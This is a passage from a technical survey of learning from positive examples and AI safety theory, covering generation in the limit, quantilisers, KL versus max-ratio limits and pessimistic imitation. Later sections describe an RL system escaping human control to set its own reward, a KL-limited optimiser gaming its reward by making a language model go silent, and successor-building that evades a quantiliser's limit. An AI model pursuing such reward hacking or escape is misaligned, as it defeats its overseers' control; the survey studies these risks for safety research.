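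They proved that a checker can do this exactly when a learner could name the set. In the number example, suppose a producer emits every number. It makes no mistakes if the true set is "all the numbers", and one mistake if the set is missing a number. The missing number could always be one the checker hasn't seen yet. The adversary from Gold's game can therefore defeat the checker too, by holding back a number until the checker reports a mistake and then showing it.

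The proof turns each kind of learner into the other. A learner that can name the set makes a good checker, because one can compare the producer's outputs with the set it names, looking at more cases at each step. In the other direction, one takes the candidates that fit the examples and treats each as if it were a producer. The checker eventually rejects every candidate that is too large, and the examples eventually eliminate every candidate that lacks a good case. The first candidate to pass both tests is then the true set. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the impossibility with the multiples of different numbers. That example is mistaken, since the greatest common divisor identifies the set.)

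Producing good cases is easier than checking them because a producer chooses its own cases and can avoid doubtful ones. A checker has to judge whatever another producer makes, including cases where the examples give no guidance.

The impossibility result is about reaching a single verdict on everything a producer could ever output. A checker can easily get any one case right in the limit by rejecting it until it appears among the good examples, which will happen if and only if the case is good. This rule would be useless to a food inspector, who would have to reject every new burrito, but it shows that the theorem doesn't rule out detecting individual mistakes.

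Labelled bad cases remove the difficulty. If the adversary must eventually show every possible case, good or bad, with a correct label, the checker can treat a producer as sound until one of its possible outputs appears with the label "bad". Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection, and they see it as support for training language models on human feedback. But the checker detects a fault only after somebody has labelled a case that the producer gets wrong. The theorem therefore assumes that even the poison nobody thought of will eventually be labelled. In practice, a classifier trained on labelled bad cases would have to generalise to others, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

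### Giving up some of the good cases

A producer can avoid mistakes by saying very little. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the extreme example of a language model that only ever outputs "I am a language model". Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method has a milder form of this weakness, because its outputs may come from smaller and smaller parts of the true set as it sees more examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a producer could have both validity (outputting only good cases) and breadth (being able to output the full range of them).

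Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, for most collections, a producer can't both output only good cases and have breadth, which they define as being able to output every good case it hasn't seen. Their examples come at random from the true set instead of from an adversary. The result covers a large class of producers, including models that write text one piece at a time, as today's language models do. It is connected to Gold's problem because a producer with both properties would, together with its examples, reproduce the true set exactly. As in Gold's problem, labelled bad examples make the task possible for every countable collection.

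The loss of breadth can be as small as one case. In the number example, a producer could draw from every number except the smallest one that hasn't appeared. If 5 is missing, then once 1 to 4 have appeared, the producer excludes only 5. If nothing is missing, it never makes a mistake, but it fails the strict test of breadth because it excludes one good number at a time.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure how much a producer gives up. In 2025, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proposed using density, roughly the share of the true set that the outputs cover, and *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) continues this approach. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) relaxes validity as well, and sets separate targets for precision, the share of outputs that are good, and recall, the share of good cases that the producer outputs.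 A writing assistant might reasonably accept a few errors in return for more variety, while Taylor would rather give up variety in burritos than accept errors.

### Knowing when it is safe to start

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's producer eventually produces only good outputs, but it can't determine when it has reached that point. In *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) study when a producer can meet two stronger standards. A stable producer eventually settles on one infinite set of outputs, all of them good. A certifiable producer can also determine from its examples that its current outputs are good.

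The paper proves that certification is possible exactly when every candidate has a finite group of members whose closure is infinite. Once the adversary has shown such a group, the producer has infinitely many cases that belong to every remaining candidate. The closure gave the same guarantee for burritos, but here the cases must also never run out.

Small changes to the number example separate the different tasks:

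| What may be missing | Produce good numbers | Name the set, or check any producer | Settle on one set of outputs | Certify the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or one number up to 1,000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Exactly one number of any size | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nothing, or one number of any size | yes | no | no | no |

In the second row, the smallest number that hasn't appeared is eventually the missing one, so the learner can settle on "all except that number". It can't certify this answer, because the number might still appear. In the third row, the adversary can stop the producer from settling. The adversary waits until the producer has chosen a set of outputs, holds back an unseen number from that set until the producer removes it, and then shows the number.

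A single example may be enough to make all of a producer's later answers right. Mansouri and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that, for every countable collection of possible sets, some producer has such an example for each set. If 5 is missing from the true set and the producer always names a number larger than any it has seen, all its answers are right once it has seen 6. But somebody who doesn't know that 5 is missing can't tell that 6 was the decisive example.

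Letting the learner ask questions helps only partly. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, introduced a version in which the learner may ask at each step whether a case it chooses belongs to the true set. Mansouri and colleagues show that with such questions, a collection that allows a producer to succeed also allows it to settle. Certification can still be impossible. A learner that asks about 1, 2, 3 and so on will find the missing number if there is one, and will then know the true set. If no number is missing, it will keep getting the answer "yes" and can never rule out a missing number further along. A burrito machine that asked a person about doubtful cases could be in the same position, unless its designers had limited the possible exceptions in advance.

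### Avoiding a second, harmful set

Some outputs are good by one standard and harmful by another, such as a correct answer that explains how to make a weapon. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) add a harmful set to the game. The adversary shows labelled examples from both the target and harmful sets, which may overlap. The producer must name new members of the target set that aren't harmful. If only finitely many such members exist, or none, it must eventually output a special symbol meaning "nothing safe to say".

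Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as naming a set in Gold's game. The producer can fail just because it must recognise when nothing safe is left. Suppose the target set is all the numbers, and the harmful set is either all the numbers or the even numbers together with every number up to some limit. The adversary shows even numbers as harmful until the producer names something as safe. The adversary then shows a few more odd numbers as harmful and waits again. If this continues forever, every number turns out to be harmful, and the producer has named numbers as safe infinitely often when it should have said nothing. If the producer instead stays silent from some point on, the adversary stops adding odd numbers, and the producer misses infinitely many safe ones.

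The proof excludes pairs of sets that differ in only finitely many cases, so it doesn't apply to the example with one missing number. The task also becomes possible if every candidate target set has infinitely many members outside every candidate harmful set. The producer can then be cautious about both, using a small candidate for the target and a large one for the harmful set. Without that assumption, such caution may leave the producer with no answer to give, even when safe answers exist. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that an overly broad definition of harm can itself make safe generation intractable, while narrow definitions may be manageable. This is plausible practical advice, but the theorem concerns a worst-case adversary and doesn't measure how quickly the difficulty grows as a real safety policy broadens.

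### From the game to a real system

The guarantee of success after some finite step is weak for a real producer. If the missing number is a billion, the producer may give a very long run of good answers before naming it. The game allows a finite number of mistakes, but a nanofactory making burritos could kill someone with its first. Success can also require an infeasible number of examples. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues found in *Language Generation* (2025) that this is true even for regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

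The basic game also has no false examples. Under Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method, a single false example permanently eliminates the true set, because the true set doesn't contain it. Later work, such as *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025), studies streams of examples that include false ones or leave out true ones.

A producer's outputs can contaminate its own training data. *GenLimitLib* (2026), which describes a library of formal proofs about these games, considers an adversary that can show the producer its own earlier outputs as good examples. This could happen to a language model trained on web pages that earlier models wrote. If the producer makes no random choices and may propose only sets from a fixed family, a family of three sets is enough for the adversary to defeat it. Without this contamination, a learner could eventually name the true set in any finite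 family.

The theorems also need the true set to be on the list, which is the realisability assumption again. Suppose the true set is missing both 5 and 9, but each set on the list is missing at most one number. The list starts with "all the numbers", then "all except 1", "all except 2" and so on. After the adversary has shown 1 to 4 and 6 to 8, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's producer settles on "all except 5". If it always names the smallest unseen member, it will wrongly answer 9 at every step from then on. No later example will correct it, because "all except 5" fits everything the adversary can show. The cruder rule of naming a number larger than any seen so far would still succeed, since it works for any finite number of gaps.

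## Limiting how far a system departs from natural examples

Unlike the guarantees for learning in the limit, the bound on risk from Taylor's bits of unnaturalness applies from the first burrito and doesn't require a list of candidate concepts. It does require the natural distribution b, which we assume for now the system knows exactly.

For the nanofactory that discards every draw from b outside its feasible set F, Armstrong gives the formula in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*. The unnaturalness in bits is

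−log₂ b(F),

where b(F) is the probability that a natural burrito lies in F. If the nanofactory can print half of all natural burritos, the result is 1 bit. If it can print only the one-in-a-trillion burritos with hostile machines in them, the result is about 40 bits.

A system can also make some burritos more often than b does without excluding the others. Let f(x) be the probability that the system makes burrito x. The general measure is

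k = log₂ max f(x)/b(x),

where the maximum is over all burritos. For the nanofactory the two formulas agree, because discarding everything outside F makes each printable burrito 1/b(F) times as likely as before.

### What the limit guarantees

Suppose burrito x does an amount of harm c(x), which may be zero but not negative. By the definition of k, f(x) is at most 2ᵏ b(x) for every burrito. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all burritos gives

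expected harm under f ≤ 2ᵏ × expected harm under b.

If a natural burrito has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody, a burrito from a system with k = 10 has at most a 1,024-in-a-billion chance, or about one in a million. This limit holds without anyone knowing what the poison is or labelling any case as bad. Even a system optimised to find the deadliest possible f couldn't exceed this risk as long as k stayed at 10.

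Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, apply the same measure to models that generate text or images. In place of b, they use a "safe" model trained without access to a particular copyrighted work. The safe model would almost never reproduce that work by accident, and a model within k bits of it is at most 2ᵏ times as likely to do so.

They also describe how to limit an existing system. The system proposes a case, and a filter accepts it only if the system is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to produce it. Otherwise the system tries again. If the filter accepts a share ν of the proposals, the accepted cases have at most k + log₂(1/ν) bits of unnaturalness. With k = 9, the bound is 10 bits if the filter accepts half of the proposals, but about 29 bits if it accepts only one in a million, so it isn't safe to keep trying until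 something passes.

### Choosing among the best natural cases

The limit leaves some room to optimise. An old suggestion is that a system should look for a good enough result instead of the best one. Taylor and colleagues point out that this works only if the system comes across easy strategies before extreme ones. Taylor's alternative is the quantiliser, which ranks the cases in b by score and draws at random from the best fraction q. A 1% quantiliser could draw 1,000 burritos from b, keep the ten with the highest scores and pick one of them at random.

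A quantiliser makes no case more than 1/q times as likely as it was under b, so it has at most log₂(1/q) bits of unnaturalness. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's paper on the method, states that a 10% quantiliser has at most 10 times the expected cost of b, and a 1% quantiliser at most 100 times. These quantilisers have at most about 3.3 and 6.6 bits of unnaturalness, respectively.

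A quantiliser achieves the highest expected score possible within this limit. If a system may multiply each natural probability by at most 1/q, it does best to apply the full factor to the highest-scoring cases until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantiliser does. A system that always makes the single best burrito has unlimited unnaturalness if burritos vary continuously, because the natural distribution b then gives any exact burrito a probability of zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that the same problem affects systems that maximise a weighted sum of a score and a reward for imitating people, since they also tend to settle on one action.

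The risk of disaster depends heavily on q. Suppose one natural plan in a thousand is disastrous, and the disastrous plans score highest. A 10% quantiliser picks a disastrous plan 1% of the time, a 1% quantiliser 10% of the time, and a 0.1% quantiliser every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

A system might also hand its task to a second system that maximises without restraint. MIRI's summary points out that a quantiliser will rarely do this if such delegation is rare under b. But *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantiliser has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilisers. If people carrying out the task often write new software, then writing software is common under b, and the limit on the quantiliser doesn't apply to what that software does.

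Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated games, each with a score that differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot got points for leaning forward, and a system that maximised the points leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers learned to imitate the recorded human attempts with the highest scores. They did better than the maximisers on the true objective in all three games, but did less well in a fairer comparison, with a system that imitated all the attempts. The strictest quantiliser, which used the top 1%, clearly beat this system at hopping, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than it in the other two games, including pinball, the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. A shortage of examples may partly explain the worse results, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

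### Limiting the average instead of the maximum

Developers of language models commonly limit a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, when they train a model to score highly. It averages the logarithm of the same ratio over the cases the system produces:

KL = Σ f(x) log₂(f(x)/b(x)).

An average can't exceed a maximum, so KL is never larger than Taylor's measure. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that both belong to one family of measures, and that every measure in the family gives the same value when a system draws from b restricted to some set. A quantiliser therefore has the same number of bits on either measure, apart from complications with ties.

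The measures differ when a system does something extreme on rare occasions. The table shows what happens if the system makes a one-in-a-billion event more likely without changing the relative frequencies of everything else.

| New probability of the event | KL | Taylor's measure |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0000085 bits | 10 bits |
| 1% | 0.22 bits | 23 bits |
| 37% | 10 bits | 28 bits |

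A 10-bit limit on KL divergence would therefore let the probability of a disaster rise from one in a billion to more than one in three, while the same limit on Taylor's measure would keep it to about one in a million.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that keeping KL divergence small can barely restrain a system if the errors in its score have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose natural scores average 2, and the chance of a score above t is 1/t² for any t above 1. A system that produced scores above a million one time in 10,000 would raise its average score by at least 100, with a KL divergence of about 0.0025 bits. If it instead produced scores above a billion one time in 10 million, its average would still rise by at least 100, with a KL divergence of about 0.0000035 bits. The system can therefore get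 a very high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, without doing anything useful. With a 10-bit limit on Taylor's measure, the average score in this example could never exceed 64.

The scoring models that Kwa and colleagues examined didn't seem to have this weakness. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and the best adversarial text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 19 bits of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening a KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit, though they doubt that real errors are independent.

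The drawback of limiting the maximum ratio is that a single outcome with a large ratio breaks the limit, even if that outcome is harmless. Vyas and colleagues think the maximum may be too strict for some uses, and they show that KL gives a similar guarantee if the ratio hardly varies between outputs. But rare, extreme outputs make the ratio vary. A commenter under *Learning a concept using only positive examples* guessed early on that Taylor's version would be harder to hack than KL, and the heavy-tailed example supports that guess.

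### New methods look unnatural

Every new way of making burritos produces burritos that earlier ways were unlikely to produce. Taylor concedes that a strict limit could paralyse a system, because the system would have to make burritos almost exactly like natural ones.

Harmless differences add up quickly. Suppose burritos have 100 independent traits, such as which way the cook folds the tortilla, and each trait has two equally common versions. If a robot kitchen always uses the same version of every trait, it always makes a combination with a natural probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, which gives it 100 bits of unnaturalness. Under a 10-bit limit, the kitchen could standardise only ten traits and would have to vary the rest at random.

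One remedy is to leave harmless traits out of the description. Van Erven and Harremoës show that describing cases in less detail can lower the measure but never raise it. If the designer describes burritos only by their ingredients, the direction of the fold no longer counts. But the guarantee then covers only harm that depends on what the description still includes. MIRI's summary mentions a related version of the quantiliser, which has to keep its impact low only within a specified domain.

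Taylor didn't have a clear solution, since someone has to decide which departures from b are safe. In a reply to a commenter, she suggested representing b as a computer program that generates burritos and letting the system make small changes to it. "Always fold to the left" is a short change, even though it makes the burritos very unnatural by the original measure. Adding instructions for building hostile machines would presumably take a much longer change. She thought the idea might work if one could find a length below which no change could introduce such machines. Nobody has proved what that length is, and a short change can be deadly if b's program already has a setting for something dangerous, such as how long the rice stays warm.

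### Lost benefits and butterfly effects

A commenter in the same discussion objected that the guarantee limits harm but not lost utility. Suppose one natural plan in a thousand brings a benefit worth a million, so natural plans are worth 1,000 on average. If those beneficial plans have low scores, a quantiliser never picks them and loses the whole 1,000 without doing any harm. The commenter was concerned that extreme cases may put humanity's entire future at stake, and the theorem doesn't limit losses of that kind.

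Counting a missed benefit as a harm doesn't help. In this example, 999 in 1,000 natural plans also miss the million, so the expected harm under b is 999,000. The limit for a 10% quantiliser is ten times that, which is more than the largest possible loss.

Butterfly effects create a similar difficulty even for burritos, since a single burrito could change the course of history, perhaps by delaying somebody for a minute. Such effects are presumably as often good as bad and cancel out on average, but the guarantee is based only on the bad ones, so the baseline harm is huge. Suppose half of all natural burritos eventually do a million units of good and the other half a million units of harm. One bit of unnaturalness is enough to discard the good half, leaving only burritos that each do a million units of harm.

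Carey gives a general version of the condition. Divide the value of an action into the score that the system knows about and a hidden part that it doesn't. If the hidden part averages zero under b and is never above some amount m, a quantiliser guarantees only that it will average at least

−m(1 − q)/q.

With q = 1/2 and m = 1,000,000, this is the loss in the burrito example. With q = 10%, the loss can be as large as nine times m. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the guarantee no longer holds.

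The danger is less immediate than the arithmetic makes it look, because a system can discard the burritos with good effects only if its ranking tracks those effects. No one in an ordinary kitchen can predict them. Taylor hoped to find a limit on how far any bounded computation could exploit them. A commenter proposed comparing the system's forecasts of the future with and without a given burrito. Large differences for nearly every burrito would suggest that the system can predict butterfly effects, while large differences for only a few would identify those few as risky. The test would miss any effect that the system failed to predict.

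### Making many burritos

Taylor regarded repeated use as a bigger problem. Van Erven and Harremoës show that when a system makes independent choices, the bits add up. A thousand burritos at 1 bit each come to 1,000 bits, so the combined guarantee limits the harm only to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the natural level.

A long series of items can be dangerous even if no single item is. Suppose natural burritos contain beans or rice equally often, and a till records each order as a 0 or a 1. A system that chooses the filling each time has 1 bit of unnaturalness per burrito, but over a million burritos it can write any million-digit message, including a harmful computer program. Taylor's own concern was that enough burritos would reveal most of f, which might contain a dangerous message.

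Cohen (2025) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that this weakness affects copyright protection. For any limit k above zero, there is a model that stays within k bits of pure coin-tossing on every prompt and still lets a user recover its entire training set with a probability above 99%. With k = 1, the model could answer each prompt with the next binary digit of the training data. A fair coin would give that digit half the time, so each answer is only twice as likely as it would be from the coin. With a smaller k, the model can toss a slightly biased coin, which gives the correct digit 50.35% of the time if k is 0.01, and the user repeats the prompt until the bias is clear.

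If the harms add, a limit on each item is enough. Suppose each natural burrito has a one-in-a-million chance of making somebody ill. A limit of 1 bit per burrito lets the system at most double that chance, so a thousand burritos cause at most 0.002 expected illnesses, compared with 0.001 for natural ones. The total stays within twice the natural level however many burritos the system makes. This reasoning fails only for harm that depends on the combination of items, such as the message at the till.

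Protecting against combinations requires limiting the whole series, which leaves much less room for improvement. If a system shares 10 bits equally among a thousand burritos, it can reject only the worst 0.7% of natural ones each time. It does better to treat the thousand as one batch and choose among the best 1/1,024 of natural batches. If quality follows a bell curve, this improves the average burrito by about 0.11 standard deviations, while using all 10 bits on a single burrito would improve that one by about 3.4. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) sets this kind of limit for language models, mainly using KL, on a whole piece of text instead of on each word. A user who sends many separate prompts could still combine the answers, as in Cohen's proof.

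Taylor suggested another way to handle a series, which is to ask how natural the choice of f is. Burritos from one real kitchen resemble each other because kitchens have habits. If one real kitchen in a thousand puts beans in everything, a system that does the same has about 10 bits of unnaturalness in total, whether it makes ten burritos or a million. A system that spelled out a program in beans and rice would get no such reduction, because no real kitchen does that.

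### When the examples change or are biased

More training data can make an unchanged system look less natural. Suppose all the examples are bean burritos, and the system makes only those. If an equal number of rice burritos is added, the share of bean burritos in b falls to half and the system's unnaturalness rises by 1 bit, even though the new examples were supposed to show that people accept more variety.

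Taylor, who credits this objection to a colleague, Benja, wasn't sure it was a problem. The measure rises much only if someone adds very many examples, and the designer can raise the limit to compensate. If b matches the proportions in the training set, doubling the set at most halves the probability of any burrito already in it, so raising the limit by one bit per doubling is always enough to keep a system that met the old limit within the new one.

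Armstrong's radioactive burrito shows what can happen when all the examples share an accidental feature. Cosmic rays from a distant explosion raise the level of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, throughout the food chain. Every training burrito contains the extra carbon-14, so under b it is a normal part of a burrito. By the time the system starts cooking, the excess has faded. No burrito it can make with ordinary ingredients matches b, so the unnaturalness of its burritos is infinite, or at least enormous.

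Its designers respond by giving the system more options. Some of the training burritos contained bits of tin foil, so b gives some probability to burritos with a little metal in them. The system can now fill its burritos with tiny machines that remove ordinary carbon atoms until the proportion of carbon-14 is right. These burritos have some probability under b, so adding the machines lowers the measured unnaturalness.

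Taylor asked whether such burritos would be very unnatural, since natural ones contain no machines. Armstrong agreed, but said that b allowed them while ruling out every normal burrito. He added that he should perhaps have chosen a better example.

Taylor's answer is sufficient if the limit stays fixed. If the burritos with machines have one chance in a trillion under b, they have about 40 bits of unnaturalness, so a system limited to 10 bits will make nothing. But someone who wants a burrito might keep raising the limit until one passes, and the first to pass will be the one with the machines.

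The bias could also cause harm that limits on the burritos themselves would not prevent. Suppose the system builds a plant to enrich its ingredients with carbon-14 and then cooks in the usual way. The burritos match b perfectly, but the plant may be dangerous, and c(x) includes only harm that depends on the burrito itself. To account for the plant, the designers would have to measure the unnaturalness of everything the system does to make a burrito. By that standard, using a nanofactory at all would be far too unnatural, because no burrito in the training set came from one.

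## When the distribution of natural examples is itself learned

A limit on unnaturalness caps the expected harm only if the system compares its burritos with the true natural distribution b. A real system has only a finite collection of burritos and a model m of b that it learned from them.

A careful model doesn't give an event zero probability just because it has never happened. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that hasn't occurred in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2) of occurring in the next one. After 1,000 burritos without rat poison, m would give rat poison a chance of about 0.1%. A system that put rat poison in every burrito would then measure its own unnaturalness at just under 10 bits, so a 10-bit limit would allow it. If no cook would ever use rat poison, the unnaturalness measured against b is infinite. Even a million clean burritos would raise the system's measurement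 to only about 20 bits.

A model that included some information about cooks would give rat poison a much lower probability, but it would still have to give unexpected examples some probability.

### Close to the model, far from the cook

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this gap for systems trained by reinforcement learning (RL), or learning by trial and error to get more reward. (This is not the Cohen who proved the copyright result.) The paper starts with an example with a single yes-or-no choice.

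Suppose a trusted cook never uses a certain ingredient, and m gives it a probability of 0.5%. The model is very good by the usual standard, since the KL divergence from the cook to the model is only about 0.007 bits. A system that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it. But the system uses the ingredient in one burrito out of 200, and the cook never does, so the system's divergence from the cook is infinite. This can happen even though the other two divergences are small, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

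Taylor's measure does add up, in the sense that

max f/b ≤ (max f/m) × (max m/b).

The guarantee about harm would therefore still hold if the designers knew that m never overestimated a probability by more than some factor. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it penalises a model heavily for giving too little probability to something that happens, but hardly at all for giving slightly too much to something that doesn't.

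### After something new happens

The main theorem by Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised system that uses Solomonoff induction to learn a model, m, from an initial period of trusted people's actions. The model then predicts what those people would do next. The system maximises a reward U, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from m over its whole lifetime.

The theorem applies when something happens for the first time. It uses K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x. If E is the new event and v is any level of reward below the best possible, then some way of acting gets more than v and has a KL divergence from m of less than

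K(U) + K(E) + K(v · m(h)) + d bits.

Here m(h) is the probability that the model gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for a search procedure. The third term is hard to interpret, but v can be rounded to make the product simpler to describe. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts how the people behave. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens, and after that predicts that the people will search for a way to get more reward than v and follow it.
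2. The second program is longer only by the length of the added instructions, which is the sum above. If that is 40 bits, Solomonoff induction gives the second program at least 2⁻⁴⁰ times the weight of the first.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data about the people can change this ratio.
4. Every program has such a twin. When E occurs, the twins together hold at least 2⁻⁴⁰ of the total weight, so m gives at least one chance in a trillion to the people suddenly maximising reward.

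A system that does the same thing incurs a total KL penalty of at most 40 bits, however long it continues. It can imitate people without penalty until a suitable event occurs. Limiting the maximum probability ratio instead of KL wouldn't help, because the proof bounds that ratio for every possible sequence of actions.

The theorem shows that a system can get nearly the maximum reward while incurring little penalty. This is worrying only if getting that reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues have in mind a system that can permanently secure maximal reward only by escaping human control and setting its own reward. The result wouldn't matter much for a system with a harmless objective.

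Other limits can be worse than a KL limit. Even if the system has a perfect model of b, a limit on total variation distance lets it move some probability straight to the actions with the highest reward, including ones the trusted people would never take. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which m assigns a probability of exactly zero.

### Why more data helps so little

In the rat-poison example, each doubling of the data added one bit to the penalty on poison. The theorem has no such term, and more data matters there only because events that have already happened no longer count as new, so the simplest new event becomes harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues ask readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event of the past month with that of their second month of life.

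They prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, including the logarithm of the amount of data and the logarithm of that logarithm. This is because reaching a particular step is itself an event, and some very large numbers have very short descriptions. For example, step 10¹² is still to come after a billion steps, and step 10¹⁰⁰ is still to come after a trillion.

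Those moments may come long after any real system has been retired, which weakens the result in practice. But new events also occur in everyday life. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still encounter unprecedented road conditions all the time.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so the theorem doesn't directly describe any existing system. Cohen and colleagues treat Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if such reasoning leaves a loophole, better predictors may come closer to having the same loophole.

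### The silent teacher

When developers penalise KL divergence in training a language model, they measure it from a reference model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is often the same language model before that stage of training. The reference model is itself learned, so there is a gap between m and b here too.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that anyone can download. In a simulated chat, the system in training wrote a teacher's lines and the original Mixtral wrote a student's. A smaller model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and these scores were the system's reward. Each chat ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

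The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the system found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to restrain it, and one large enough to do so kept the system from learning anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole chat, either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

When the system was allowed 20 nats of divergence from the original Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, which each receive a reward of 0.5 because their tone is neutral. The system also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into each chat. Most of the divergence came in the first few lines, because after several silent turns the original Mixtral also assigned a higher probability to silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of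 10 nats, the system couldn't make every reply empty, but it used nearly all of the allowed divergence to move in that direction.

GPT-3.5, another language model, compared pairs of chats and rated the original Mixtral's teacher better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. When the chat was twice as long but the budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20.

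With a budget of 10 nats, the system can adopt a behaviour that Mixtral would show on its own about once in 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 of the real conversations behind the training data. If they are right, the system stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats away from the people the model imitates. Their doubt is plausible, but they didn't count such conversations.

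The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the system had learned too little. It doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal behaviour tends to be simple, since silence is simple whatever the reward is. It does show an optimiser using a limited budget to push a language model into a simple pattern, then keeping it there using little more of that budget.

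### Granting only what every plausible model grants

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the system against a model that never overestimates the probability of an action. They take this model from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes a pessimistic imitator. The imitator keeps a list of plausible models of the person it imitates and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

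The table shows an invented example with three plausible models of a cook.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use beans | 60% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Use rice | 40% | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Use squid | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask the cook | – | – | – | 20% |

An ordinary Bayesian learner would average the three models and give squid a small probability, which an optimiser could increase. The pessimistic imitator rules squid out. The method is close to a probabilistic version of the closure, and like KWIK learning it queries a person when the candidate models disagree.

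If the plausible models include the true model of the cook, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the cook does. Any system within 10 bits of the imitator is therefore within 10 bits of the cook, by either KL or Taylor's measure. This closes the loophole in the theorem. The plausible models may still include one in which the cook starts maximising reward after a strange event, but they also include the true one, and the imitator uses the lower probability for each action.

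To make the list, the imitator ranks the models by their probability given the data. It keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. If the true model starts with probability w, the chance that it ever drops off the list is at most α/w. For example, if w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that chance is at most 0.1%. The designer has to guess w to choose α, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to do so.

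A smaller α makes the imitator safer but also makes it ask more often. The paper proves that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum, so asking becomes rarer over time, but this still allows many questions. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask around 2,000 questions in its first million steps and would never stop asking.

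In a toy example, the imitator did much better than the theory guarantees. It stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each with unknown preferences about four features, such as vegetarian options. There were about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. About three steps in eight involved a request from a client, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of requests. If all the models start out equally likely, the theorem's upper limit on the sum of cubes for this example is roughly 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful for planning how much help to provide.

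The method also needs realisability. The paper concedes that this is often unrealistic for a computer model of a human, but suggests that a close approximation may be enough.

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator or approximate it faithfully, so they couldn't test it on a language model. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards it, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour will limit what a very capable system can achieve.

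*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes something related, a "Scientist AI" that weighs several competing theories by their probability to avoid overconfidence. This ordinary Bayesian approach seems well suited to answering questions, but the theorem above shows why averaging the theories this way would only weakly limit an optimiser.

### Sampling from several models

A method from late 2025 makes something similar to the pessimistic minimum practical for models that already exist. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s models in a group are safe, without knowing which ones. In each round, the procedure picks a model at random, draws a case from it and accepts the case with probability

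(average of the s lowest probabilities for the case) / (average of all the models' probabilities for it).

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer.

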